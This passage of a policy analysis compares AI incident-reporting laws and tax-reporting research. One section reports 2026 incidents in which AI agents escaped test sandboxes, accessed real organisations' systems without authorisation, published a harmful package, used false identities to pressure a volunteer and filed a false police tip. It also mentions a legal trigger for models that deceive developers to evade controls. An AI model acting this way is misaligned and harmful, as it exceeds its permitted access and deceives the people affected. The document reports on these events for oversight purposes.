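A provider must report an incident that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (Freshfields, 2025) summarises the draft guidance on these criteria that the Commission published in September 2025. The link to the harm can be indirect, so a provider must report if its system misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment. A violation of fundamental rights counts only if it is serious and affects many people,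 and damage to property counts only if it exceeds 5% of the purchase price.

Companies that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, must tell the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident. If they can't reach the provider, they take over its reporting duties. Where another EU law already requires equivalent incident reports, for example in energy or banking, incidents are reported under that law, and the AI authority receives reports only of fundamental rights violations. A count of an authority's AI Act reports would therefore miss many power-grid incidents, which may well be among the most serious.

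### Choosing the country

Under the draft guidance, providers are to report to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred. If the exact place is unknown, they use the deployer's business location. The first field of the European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, is for the authority of the country where the incident occurred.

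Suppose an American developer, whose legal representative in the EU is in Ireland, supplies a recruitment tool to a Spanish company. The company uses it to hire staff in Portugal, and the tool rejects hundreds of applicants because of their ethnicity. On the most natural reading, the incident occurred in Portugal, so the Portuguese authority receives the report, although it arguably occurred in Madrid, where the company ran the tool from its office. If nobody can tell where the applicants were, the report goes to Spain.

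Under the Digital Omnibus, the report may go to the AI Office instead of a national authority, because the Office now supervises tools that developers build on their own models. The Office must then promptly pass the relevant information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated (here, Ireland). National authorities still supervise some systems, including those for critical infrastructure and many of those that banks and police forces supply. For most other high-risk products that frontier developers build on their own models, the EU now requires that the provider's country be informed, rather than the country where the harm occurred.

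The Portuguese authority may still hear of the case, because the AI Office must notify it before restricting the tool in Portugal. The authority can also ask the Office to act against a suspected violation, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. But the authority must give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its request, which it can't do if it doesn't know about the incident. Tax inspectors had much the same problem before country-by-country reporting.

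Having one central office makes sense because it can notice the same fault in several countries and is better placed than 27 national authorities to question a large American developer. But this doesn't explain why the Office should have to inform only the provider's country. The amendment could have required it to inform the countries where the harm occurred as well, with little extra work.

### California and New York

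California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or tampers with them, and a person dies or is injured;
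- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke this.

The penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so, so the fourth part of the duty is missing. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it has since been amended to follow California's law more closely, but it gives developers much less time to report.

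Neither law assigns an incident to a country. A report in California must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved a model in internal use, but not where the harm occurred. The state may pass reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but foreign governments are not listed as recipients. California's emergency officials could therefore learn of a serious incident in Brazil before the Brazilian government does.

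The Californian and European rules also share some gaps, according to work by Gomez and colleagues that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* draws on. Neither set of rules has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, or a duty to report near misses.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most countries, like country C in the specimen table, have users but no frontier developer. The same paper is the fullest survey of what these countries' laws require. It covers 19 countries and the European Union, none of which had a developer above California's compute threshold. France and Canada qualified because Mistral's and Cohere's models fell below that threshold. The survey excludes the United States and China.

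Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and bills, and read the original texts rather than summaries. They found 101 relevant documents and asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction. They recorded a jurisdiction as having no rule only after completing the search, to distinguish it from one that nobody had examined.

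For serious incident reporting, the researchers recorded 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of report, and 78 confirmed absences. There are only twenty jurisdictions, and the researchers seem to have recorded most of the absences document by document, so the count by jurisdiction is more informative. Eight jurisdictions have no reporting duty of any kind: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have one only through EU law.

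Few of the 27 provisions pass the four-part test.

| Reporting provisions in the twenty jurisdictions | Number |
|---|---|
| All that impose or recommend a report | 27 |
| Set a deadline in hours or days | 6 |
| Attach a consequence to silence | 6 |
| Do both | 3 |
| Apply to the provider of the AI | 9 |
| Apply to the provider, bind it and are in force | 3, all from the EU |

Two of the three provisions with both a deadline and a consequence are European. The third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with their own use of generative AI.

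South Korea comes closest to the EU in other respects, but its binding AI law creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. Korea's only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, so a bank might report a failure that the model's developer has no duty to report. A draft notice under the law, which was out for consultation during the study, may close part of this gap.

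India has more reporting provisions than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, and some deliberately omit penalties. Its AI governance guidelines propose a national incident database without penalties, on the theory that companies will report more if they don't fear punishment. This is a reasonable objection to the four-part test. Fining companies for failing to report encourages them to disclose the incidents they find, but may also discourage them from looking hard for incidents. India's approach avoids that problem but depends on companies wanting to report.

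Many countries rely on reporting channels they built for other problems, such as cyberattacks, money laundering or data breaches. One advantage is that the regulators already know the companies and have powers over them. But even a serious AI failure may trigger none of these channels if it leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment.

None of the twenty jurisdictions has given any body the job of combining reports from different developers. An AI country report would add up one developer's incidents across countries, but an authority would still have to compare several developers' tables to notice that their models were failing in the same way.

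The researchers chose the study's sample deliberately, so its proportions don't describe the world as a whole. They examined what the documents require, which can differ from what companies do. The sample includes no binding AI rules from Japan, for example, but an expert told them that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". They also left out duties to report near misses, which would have been the relevant duties in the summer of 2026.

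### The incidents of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face is an American company with a large office in Paris and users worldwide, so even this fairly simple case could have concerned more than one government.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The test instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the tests had left a connection open. The earliest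 incidents dated from April. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July and at first reached only two, neither of which had noticed anything.

Anthropic did not name the countries involved. In one incident, a model put a harmful software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Those systems could have been in anywhere from one to 15 countries. In its account, Anthropic mentions no public authority among those it told, though it may have told one. By September, Anthropic had widened its search, found a fourth incident and said it had notified all affected parties, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

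Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks, with internet access and without some safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

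AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. Before publishing its account, AISI told GitHub, the American platform that hosts the project, and the two worked together to notify affected users. AISI also contacted others affected, but did not say which countries they were in. The account was public by 5 August, when Willison (2026) quoted from the technical report.

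The last case took place in a single country. On 18 July Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip. Anderson (2026) adds in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that a model also submitted forms to another government website, which Anthropic did not name. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

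| Case | Countries known to be involved | Who was told | Time from the act | Time from discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security tests | United States (developer); affected organisations' countries not named | Testing partner, affected organisations, public | About three to four months for the earliest | 3 days |
| AISI's security tests | United Kingdom (tester), United States (developers and GitHub); other affected parties' countries not named | GitHub, affected users and others, public | At most 11 days for GitHub | At most 8 days for GitHub |
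| False tip in Philadelphia | United States | Police, then public | 81 days | Unclear |

Probably no law required anyone to report these three cases to a government. Nobody died or was injured, so most of California's reporting triggers don't apply. The remaining trigger applies only when a model deceives its own developer, and Mythos 5 deceived a volunteer on a software project. Britain has no binding duty to report, but its government knew about the AISI case at once because its own institute had run the tests.

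The European position is less clear. Stolen passwords and a few hundred database records probably fall short of the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Code of Practice fits better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the Act exempts the testing of models before they go on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Lawyers could disagree about whether the exemption covers a test that reached the real world by accident. Even if Article 55 did apply, the report would go to the AI Office, and the government of an affected country outside the EU would have no right to see it.

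Shorter deadlines would have made little difference in the case of Anthropic's security tests. The deadlines in these laws start when the developer discovers or becomes aware of the incident, and Anthropic contacted the organisations three days after finding the three incidents. Most of the delay came earlier, when nobody had read the evidence in the company's records. The same may be true of the Philadelphia case. If Anthropic found the false tip only in early October, it could have met even New York's 72-hour deadline, although the police would still have waited 81 days.

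## Did confidential reports to tax authorities change what firms did?

Large companies have filed country-by-country reports with tax authorities since 2016, and the reports seem to have reduced tax avoidance a little. In the most believable estimates, European companies' effective tax rates rose by one or two percentage points, while researchers found no change among American companies. Some companies also responded in ways governments hadn't intended, such as moving staff to low-tax countries or keeping their revenue just under the reporting threshold.

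Only tax authorities see these reports, so if companies changed their behaviour, it was probably because of what they thought the authorities would learn, rather than because they feared bad publicity.

### Two ways to measure the effect

Comparing companies' taxes before and after 2016 would be misleading. According to *Income Shifting Aggressiveness and the Regulatory Environment*, multinationals had been shifting income less aggressively since about 2011–13, several years before the first reports. Many governments were also cutting their tax rates. Researchers therefore need to compare companies that had to file with similar ones that didn't, which they can find just below the €750 million threshold.

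Alder and Birch are two hypothetical makers of kitchen appliances. Alder has annual revenue of €740 million and Birch has €760 million. Both sell in a dozen countries and have a subsidiary somewhere with low taxes. Only Birch must file a country-by-country report.

Difference-in-differences compares how the two companies changed. Suppose Alder's effective tax rate fell from 27% in 2014 to 25% in 2018, while Birch's fell from 25% to 24%. Birch's rate fell by one percentage point less than Alder's, so the report is estimated to have raised Birch's rate by one percentage point. This assumes that without the report Birch's rate would also have fallen by two points. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two groups' rates moved together in earlier years. Including companies much larger than Birch makes the result more general but the assumption less likely to hold, because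 a €10 billion company may face pressures that Alder doesn't.

Regression discontinuity needs data only from the years after the rule began. The researcher plots companies' tax rates against their revenue, fits one line for companies below €750 million and another for those above, and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold. If the line for the smaller companies reaches 24% there and the line for the larger ones starts at 26%, the estimated effect is two percentage points. The method works if nothing else changes at €750 million and companies can't choose which side they are on. Even then, the result applies only to companies roughly the size of Alder and Birch.

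### Effective tax rates

In *The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance*, Hugger (2019) found that the effective tax rate of companies that had to file reports rose by 0.975 percentage points relative to a comparison group, from an average of 28.6%. Hugger used difference-in-differences on 11,083 companies from 98 countries between 2010 and 2018. About 3,200 had to file reports, and the rest had revenue of at least a quarter of the reporting threshold. Hugger excluded companies within 10% of the threshold on either side, and also excluded 2015, when companies already knew the rule was coming.

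The main weakness is that other things happened to large companies at about the same time. *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure* (De Simone and Olbert, 2021) mentions the European Commission's investigations into illegal state aid and the leak of Luxembourg's private tax arrangements, both of which may have affected the biggest companies most. Hugger partly addressed this worry by repeating his test as if the threshold were twice as high, and he found no effect there. If general pressure on big companies had caused the rise, it would probably have shown up at the higher threshold too.

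The effect also varied a good deal from one kind of company to another.

| Companies in Hugger's study | Rise in effective tax rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0 |
| Headquarters in the EU | 2.1 |
| Headquarters outside the United States | 1.3 |
| Headquarters in the United States | Close to 0 |
| Parent company files the report, which governments can exchange | 1.8 |
| Only a subsidiary files, and governments don't exchange the report | 0.2 |

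The last two rows are perhaps the most useful. Where the parent's home country had no filing rule, another country could demand the report from a local subsidiary, but it did not share the report with other countries. Companies in this position hardly changed their behavior. Hugger concludes that the reports had more effect when they gave more authorities new information, which would presumably hold for AI as well. He explains the large European figure differently, suggesting that European companies may have been preparing for publication after the Commission proposed in 2016 to make the reports public.

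The timing supports the idea that the exchange of reports between governments mattered. The estimated rise was about 0.7 points in 2016 and 0.6 in 2017, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. It was 1.7 points in 2018, when governments first exchanged reports. Over those three years, the share of companies with only a local filing duty fell from more than 40% to 7.5%.

Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, studied only EU multinationals, also up to 2018, and used both methods. Effective tax rates rose by one to two percentage points, close to Hugger's European result. But the profits reported by subsidiaries in low-tax countries did not change significantly over the three years, although there was some evidence that profit shifting declined from 2018. This doesn't quite fit the rise in tax rates, because the reports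 were meant to raise them by bringing profits back from those countries. Companies can lower their tax in other ways, and they may have given up some of those first.

The largest estimate comes from Tuinsma, De Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Corporate Transparency on Tax Avoidance*. They applied regression discontinuity to EU multinationals with revenue within about €184 million of the €750 million threshold and found a rise of five to six points. There was no such jump at the threshold before 2016, which supports the finding.

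The sample is small, though. It has 760 observations, each covering one company in one year, so it includes even fewer companies. The simplest estimate is 5.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 12. The preferred estimate, 6.1 points, looks far more precise, with an interval from 4 to 8, partly because it removes the effect of everything that stays constant about each company. Such an estimate depends heavily on companies that crossed the threshold during the three years, and there can't have been many of them.

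### American companies

The best evidence on American companies comes from Nessa, Persson and colleagues, whose abstract appears in UNC Tax Center's *What do we know about the effects of country-by-country reporting?*. They used confidential US tax records for 2011 to 2018, while most other researchers in this field use Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts that has patchy data on tax havens. Using several methods, they found no evidence that reporting led American multinationals to shift less income or move their activities for tax reasons.

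*Could Country-by-Country Reporting Increase Profit Shifting?* (Doeleman, Langenmayr and Schindler, 2026) summarises the two reasons Nessa and colleagues give for this. American companies already had to describe their foreign subsidiaries to the Internal Revenue Service on Form 5471, so the new reports overlapped heavily with what the agency had. The United States also stayed out of the main multilateral exchange agreement and shares its reports with fewer countries than others do, so foreign authorities learned less about American companies than about, say, German ones.

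The study could have missed an effect, and its data stop in 2018, just after a large cut in the US corporate tax rate changed the incentives. But Hugger, using different data, also found an effect close to zero for American companies. Together, the two results make it fairly likely that the reports changed little for the American companies at the centre of the public debate about tax avoidance.

### The missing tax revenue

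Hugger calculated that if companies' effective tax rate rose by one percentage point of their profits and nothing else changed, the average OECD country would collect about €800 million more a year, and all OECD countries together would collect €28 billion more. But he found no rise in companies' tax payments as a share of their assets.

Because the rate rose while payments stayed the same, taxable profits must have been lower than they would otherwise have been. Revenue grew 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly at the reporting companies than in the comparison group, and pre-tax profit grew 5.0 points more slowly. Investment fell slightly as a share of assets. One interpretation is that higher taxes made expansion less attractive.

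Another possibility is that some companies prepared for the rule by recording losses earlier, which they could usually deduct from later profits. The share of reporting companies that made a loss was about 10.5% from 2012 to 2014, rose to 13.3% in 2015 and then declined. Hugger doesn't treat this as conclusive, and 2015 was also a bad year for oil and mining companies.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Growth in tax payments slowed by 5.8 points, slightly more than growth in profits, which by itself would not raise the effective rate. Filling in a confidential table also seems unlikely to have slowed a company's sales growth by more than two points. Large companies may have been growing more slowly for some other reason, which would make the comparison group less suitable than it looks.

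Tuinsma and colleagues suggest that the reports may have brought in about €26 billion a year. They calculated this by multiplying the profits of all the reporting companies in their data by six percent. But the six points apply to companies near the threshold, and most of the profits belong to much larger ones. Tuinsma and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact estimate, and Hugger's result is a good reason to heed that warning.

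### Companies with subsidiaries in tax havens

A small average effect could still be valuable if it came from the worst offenders. Economists disagree on whether to expect this. Both sides start from a 1972 model of tax evasion by Allingham and Sandmo, in which a taxpayer weighs the money saved against the risk of getting caught. In the version that Tuinsma and colleagues use, a company avoids tax when the following is positive:

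(1 − p) × a × T − p × S

Here T is the tax avoided, S is the penalty, p is the chance of detection, and a is the company's aggressiveness, from 0 for a company that refuses to avoid tax to 1 for one that wants to avoid as much as it can. The software company in the earlier example saved €7 million in tax. Suppose the penalty is €14 million and the reports raise the chance of detection from 10% to 20%.

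| Value of avoiding tax | 10% chance of detection | 20% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Very aggressive company (a = 1) | €4.9 million | €2.8 million |
| Moderately aggressive company (a = 0.3) | €0.5 million | −€1.1 million |

The moderately aggressive company stops while the very aggressive one carries on, but this assumes that the risk rises equally for both. Hugger expects the authorities to use the reports to find the most aggressive companies, which would raise the risk most for those companies and make them respond most. A study of takeovers by Afrin and colleagues, listed by the UNC Tax Center, offers some support for this. Buyers paid smaller premiums for companies that had to file reports, and the drop was larger for companies that avoided more tax. The buyers apparently expected those companies to have more trouble with the authorities.

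Tuinsma and colleagues tested their prediction by splitting their sample into four groups. They counted a company as low-tax if its effective tax rate before 2016 was below the median for its country and year.

| Before the reports | Subsidiary in a tax haven | Observations | Change in effective tax rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-tax | No | 173 | −0.8 (not significant) |
| High-tax | Yes | 157 | −0.5 (not significant) |
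| Low-tax | No | 182 | +6.2 |
| Low-tax | Yes | 168 | +1.5 (weakly significant) |

Almost all of the effect came from low-tax companies without a known subsidiary in a tax haven. With a different list of havens, the rise for the group with haven subsidiaries was no longer significant.

Hugger, by contrast, found that companies with low tax rates before the reform responded more strongly than others. The two findings are compatible, because the two low-tax groups in the table, taken together, saw their rates rise by about four points on average, while the high-tax companies' rates didn't rise. Hugger didn't test for differences within the low-tax group because his data on haven subsidiaries were too incomplete. Tuinsma and colleagues used the same database and acknowledge that it may miss some subsidiaries, so some of their moderately aggressive companies may have had an unrecorded haven subsidiary.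 The haven group's weak response is plausible, but the finding is based on only 168 observations and an imperfect classification of companies.

Another problem, raised by Doeleman and colleagues, is that a country-by-country report shows how much profit a group has in a haven but not which countries the profit came from. Suppose a group shifts €10 million from a country with a 30% tax rate and €10 million from one with a 15% rate, all to a haven with no tax. Once authorities can see the €20 million, the group decides that €12 million is the most it can keep there without inviting audits. Shifting €1 million out of the 30% country saves €300,000 in tax, compared with €150,000 for the 15% country, so the group might take the whole €12 million from the 30% country. Total shifting would then fall by €8 million, but the 30% country would lose €2 million more in taxable profit than before.

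In their model, this happens only if the expected cost of audits is high enough compared with the cost of designing the arrangements. To see whether it happened in practice, they ran a difference-in-differences analysis of more than 45,000 subsidiaries of about 6,000 multinationals. Profitability fell in tax havens and rose in low-tax countries, as one would hope, but it also fell in high-tax countries. They estimate that Germany lost about 1.8% of the corporate tax it had been collecting from the affected subsidiaries.

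This finding is the most important revision of the earlier results, because it implies that some of the governments that pushed for the reports may have lost tax revenue from them. It also conflicts with Hugger's finding that high-tax subsidiaries' share of group profits rose. Doeleman and colleagues suggest his smaller sample as one possible reason. His result was also fragile, since it disappeared when he looked only at subsidiaries outside the parent's home country. But profitability in high-tax countries could have fallen for reasons unrelated to tax, and the haven figures come from the same patchy database. For now, the evidence that total shifting fell seems stronger than the evidence that high-tax countries ended up worse off.

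### Moving staff and assets

The software company's report would show €35 million of profit and only four employees in Country B. The company could make this look more normal by paying the subsidiary there a smaller royalty, which would bring profit back to Country A. But it could also send employees to B or close offices in A.

De Simone and Olbert found evidence that companies increased their real activity in European countries with preferential tax regimes. They followed European subsidiaries of multinationals from 2012 to 2018, with nearly 690,000 observations, and focused on six countries with such regimes: Switzerland, Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands. Compared with subsidiaries of smaller groups, subsidiaries of reporting companies in these countries increased their investment in tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, by an extra two percent or so of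 total assets after the reports began. Their spending on staff grew by 5.2 percentage points more. For the average subsidiary, these increases equal roughly €14–16 million in tangible assets and €4.6 million in labour costs. The differences in the rest of Europe were much smaller.

Regression discontinuity gave a similar increase in tangible assets but a far larger one in labour costs, of 17.6 to 18.9%. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. Total investment by the reporting companies did not change detectably, which suggests that they moved activity instead of adding to it. De Simone and Olbert lacked good accounts for subsidiaries outside Europe, so they could not trace where all of the activity came from. The extra investment in tangible assets came from groups with little exposure to exit taxes, which some countries charge when a company moves its assets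 abroad. One would expect this if the groups were relocating.

The same companies also simplified their structures. Just above the threshold, they had roughly 18 to 30% fewer subsidiaries in tax havens worldwide than expected, and 11 to 16% fewer in the six preferential countries. They had fewer subsidiaries in places like Ireland but more staff and equipment there. Some of the drop may have come from removing inactive subsidiaries, since the total number of subsidiaries also fell. Even that would make an auditor's job easier, because there would be fewer layers to work through.

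It is hard to say how much of this is a success. The OECD wanted profits to match real activity, and a subsidiary with 200 engineers has a better claim to its profits than one with four employees. But a government that lost both the profits and the engineers would be unhappy with the result. De Simone and Olbert also found that investment at the reporting companies became less responsive to business opportunities, which suggests that tax was influencing where they invested.

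Joshi, Markle and Robinson (2026), in *Private Country-by-Country Reporting and the Misalignment between Profits and Economic Activity*, used regression discontinuity on companies subject to the EU rule and found that profits and real activity moved closer together overall. However, subsidiaries outside tax havens that had a lot of activity and little profit, like the business in Country A, reduced the mismatch by cutting their fixed assets. Country A's government might take an improved ratio in the next report for good news, even though the company had simply shrunk there.

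### Staying below the threshold

Birch, with revenue of €760 million, could also drop below €750 million by delaying a large sale until January or selling off a small division. It would then not have to file a report for the following year.

Hugger looked for companies keeping their revenue just below the reporting threshold by comparing the revenue distribution of the same 8,542 companies before and after the reform. From 2010 to 2014, an average of 235 had revenue between 90% and 100% of the threshold. The number was 5.7% higher in 2016, 11.2% higher in 2017 and 21.0% higher in 2018, or about 50 extra companies in 2018. The increase was about five times as large among companies with below-median tax rates as among those with higher rates, and it was larger for private companies than for listed ones. In 2017, almost 31% of the companies in this range had been above the threshold the year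 before, compared with just under 19% before the reform.

Not all of the increase was avoidance. Over the three years, the share of companies just below the threshold rose by 12.6%, but the share just above it also rose, by about 8% on average. Hugger suggests that some companies may have tried to stay below the threshold and failed, but ordinary growth could also have moved more companies into the range on both sides of it. He therefore made a second estimate by comparing the number of companies just below the threshold with a smooth curve through the rest of the distribution in the same years, and found 27.6% more than the curve predicted.

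In a later paper, *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting*, Hugger (2025) estimates that the true numbers may be about twice as high, because his database covers only around half of the companies that file reports. That would mean roughly 100 companies avoided reporting in 2018, when about 7,000 filed. This loses little information, and the companies that escape are among the smallest the rule was meant to cover.

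It matters more for the research, because regression discontinuity assumes that companies don't choose their side of the threshold. Suppose there are 100 companies just below it and 100 just above. In each group, 20 avoid a lot of tax and pay 10%, and the other 80 pay 30%, so both averages are 26%. If five of the avoiders above the threshold move below it, the average below falls to 25.2% and the average above rises to 26.8%. A researcher would find a jump of 1.6 points at the threshold, even though no company paid more tax.

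Joshi tested for such sorting and found none, as did Tuinsma and colleagues. Hugger thinks Joshi's test used too wide a range of revenue to detect it, since companies seem to cluster in a fairly narrow band. De Simone and Olbert acknowledge a slight irregularity at the threshold and checked their results by leaving out the companies just below it. Sorting probably doesn't explain all of a six-point jump, but it makes such a large figure harder to accept.

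### How large the effect probably was

The choice of method explains much of the difference between the estimates. According to Tuinsma and colleagues, Joshi's regression discontinuity also gave a rise of five to six points, with large standard errors. Joshi's headline result, from a different method applied to the same European companies, was a rise of one to two points.

Both numbers could be right for the companies they describe. Tuinsma and colleagues argue that tax authorities already knew the strategies of the very largest companies, so the reports told them more about medium-sized ones. If that is true, the effect near €750 million should be larger than the average for all reporting companies. But their own results cast some doubt on the six points. Weighting the estimates for their four groups by the number of observations gives an average of only about 1.7 points. That gap is troublingly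 large, even though a regression doesn't have to weight the groups this way and the split leaves out 80 observations.

How much tax rates could rise depends partly on how much profit firms were shifting. A study by Fuest, Hugger and Neumeier in the UNC Tax Center's list used the confidential reports of German multinationals. These companies recorded 9% of their global profits in tax havens, and about 40% of that was there because of profit shifting, or 3.6% of their global profits. If they had paid 28% tax on this money instead of nothing, their overall tax rate would have risen by about one percentage point. This rough calculation ignores profits shifted to countries not usually called havens and uses data from after the reports began, when some shifting may already have stopped. Still, it suggests that a rise of one or two points would be a fairly substantial response for an average company,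 and that six would be surprising.

The evidence is thinnest for the companies that governments worried about most. Comparing companies near the €750 million revenue threshold can't show what a company with €50 billion of revenue did. Hugger's main sample leaves out companies with revenue above about €19 billion, 25 times the threshold. Adding them barely changed his average, but there are so few of them that it wouldn't have changed much whatever they did. Most of these studies also use data that end in 2018, only months after the first exchange of reports, so they measure how companies prepared for scrutiny more than how they reacted to audits. The Australian figures, from several years later, show that Apple still had lightly taxed income in Singapore. The arrangement may be legal, but years of confidential reporting had not ended it.

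## Did publishing the reports change more?

Publication seems to have changed the behaviour of some companies but not of companies in general. After the EU agreed in 2021 that large multinationals would have to publish their reports, the average company's tax rate did not clearly change. Rates rose in energy and real estate but fell among large banks, which the EU had exempted. Earlier rules had required banks, oil companies and mining companies to publish similar figures, and researchers still disagree about whether the banks paid more tax as a result.

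### Detection and pressure

*The power of financial transparency* (Johannesen and Larsen, 2016) briefly describes two ways disclosure can raise a company's tax bill. It can help tax authorities detect avoidance, and it can lead the public to pressure companies that pay little tax.

An inspector who reads the software company's report can open an audit even if the report stays confidential. If the report is published, a journalist can write about the four employees in Country B. Customers might then leave and campaigners might protest, which might worry investors, and the company might give up the arrangement even if it is legal.

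Confidential reports work only through detection, but a new public report can work through both detection and publicity. If tax rates then rise, it is hard to tell why. The EU's 2021 directive offers a way to separate the two effects because it covers companies that already file more detailed reports in confidence. Tax authorities therefore learned little from publication, and companies had few extra costs to prepare the figures. Müller, Spengel and Weck (2024) argue in *How do investors value the publication of tax information?* that any reaction should therefore come from publication itself.

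The separation isn't perfect. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that public anger could push politicians to tighten the law or its enforcement. A published report might also contain figures that a government never received in confidence because it has no exchange relationship with the parent company's country.

Under the EU's rule for banks, banks began publishing before the confidential reports existed, so tax authorities and the public received new figures at about the same time. The effect of publishing therefore can't be separated from the effect of giving tax authorities the figures. An AI country report that was public from the start would resemble the bank rule, since most governments don't have the figures today. If governments collected the reports in confidence for some years and then published them, the 2021 directive would be the better comparison.

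### European banks

Overesch and Wolff (2019) found that multinational banks' tax expense rose after the rule took effect, relative to that of banks the rule didn't cover. The rise was larger at banks with a lot of business in tax havens. They later published the study as *Financial Transparency to the Rescue* (2021). Eberhartinger, Speitmann and Sureth-Sloane (*Banks' tax disclosure, financial secrecy, and tax haven heterogeneity*, 2025) summarise the published result more narrowly, saying that effective tax rates rose significantly only at banks with operations in havens.

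Joshi, Outslay and colleagues (2020), in *Does Public Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, found "limited evidence" that banks' financial subsidiaries shifted less income from 2015 onwards, but no robust change in the banks' overall effective tax rates. Eberhartinger and colleagues describe a study by Brown, who found that European banks' tax rates fell relative to those of insurers.

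| Study | Banks compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overesch and Wolff | Mainly banks outside the rule | Tax expense | Rose, especially at banks active in havens |
| Joshi and colleagues | Insurers, for tax rates | Income shifting; overall tax rate | Limited evidence of less shifting; no robust change in the rate |
| Brown | Insurers | Overall tax rate | Fell |
| Eberhartinger and colleagues | Insurers | Number of subsidiaries in tax havens | Fell by about a third relative to insurers |

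Some of these results are consistent with each other. Suppose a bank earns €1 billion a year and stops shifting €20 million of it from a country with a 25% tax rate to a haven with no tax. It then pays €5 million more in tax, which raises its overall rate by half a percentage point. Ordinary year-to-year changes could easily hide an increase that small. The bank could also save the same amount of tax another way.

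The studies disagree about banks' overall tax rates, which rose in one study, stayed much the same in another and fell in a third. The choice of comparison group probably explains part of the disagreement. If insurers' tax rates rose for unrelated reasons, banks' rates would appear to rise less, or fall more, when compared with insurers' rates than with those of other banks. Governments also imposed new levies on banks after the financial crisis, and Eberhartinger and colleagues warn that these may have affected the rates too. The evidence is too mixed to support the claim that the rule made banks in general pay more tax.

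Eberhartinger and colleagues counted subsidiaries instead of using tax rates. Their data came from the annual accounts of 31 of the EU's largest banks and 29 insurers from 2011 to 2019. After the rule began, the banks' number of tax-haven subsidiaries fell by about 32.5% relative to the insurers'. Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, went from 101 such subsidiaries in 2013 to 23 in 2019.

Most banks did nothing that drastic. The fall in banks' haven subsidiaries was not statistically significant on its own, while the number of insurers' haven subsidiaries rose significantly. If banks closed 15% of their haven subsidiaries and insurers added 26%, for example, the banks' number would fall by 32.5% relative to the insurers'. The finding therefore depends on assuming that banks would otherwise have expanded in havens as insurers did. The number of banks' subsidiaries outside havens didn't change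 relative to insurers', so a general cutback by banks after the financial crisis is a less likely explanation.

The reduction was mostly in small havens with little real economy and in havens with strict financial secrecy. There was no significant change in seven larger havens, including Singapore, Switzerland and Ireland. Banks already listed their subsidiaries in their accounts, so the reports mainly added their profit and staff numbers in each country. A bank could explain real offices in Singapore more easily than a shell company on a small island.

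Banks that had received less bad press before the rule cut their haven subsidiaries more. Eberhartinger and colleagues suggest that these banks had more of a reputation to lose, while others had already accepted the damage. A bank that closes a subsidiary may not pay more tax, though, because it can avoid tax in other ways or may not have been using that subsidiary to avoid tax.

### Before the first EU reports

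The best evidence on the 2021 directive comes from before most companies had published anything. Soffe and Incerti (2026), in *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming*, studied publicly listed companies headquartered in Europe. They used difference-in-differences to compare companies above the €750 million threshold, or likely to grow past it, with smaller ones, before the announcement (2019 to 2021) and after it (2022 and 2023). They measured the tax each company paid in cash worldwide as a share of its worldwide pre-tax profit.

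They repeated the comparison for four groups of countries, from the EU alone to the whole of Europe.

| Companies | Change in effective tax rate across the four groups (percentage points) |
|---|---|
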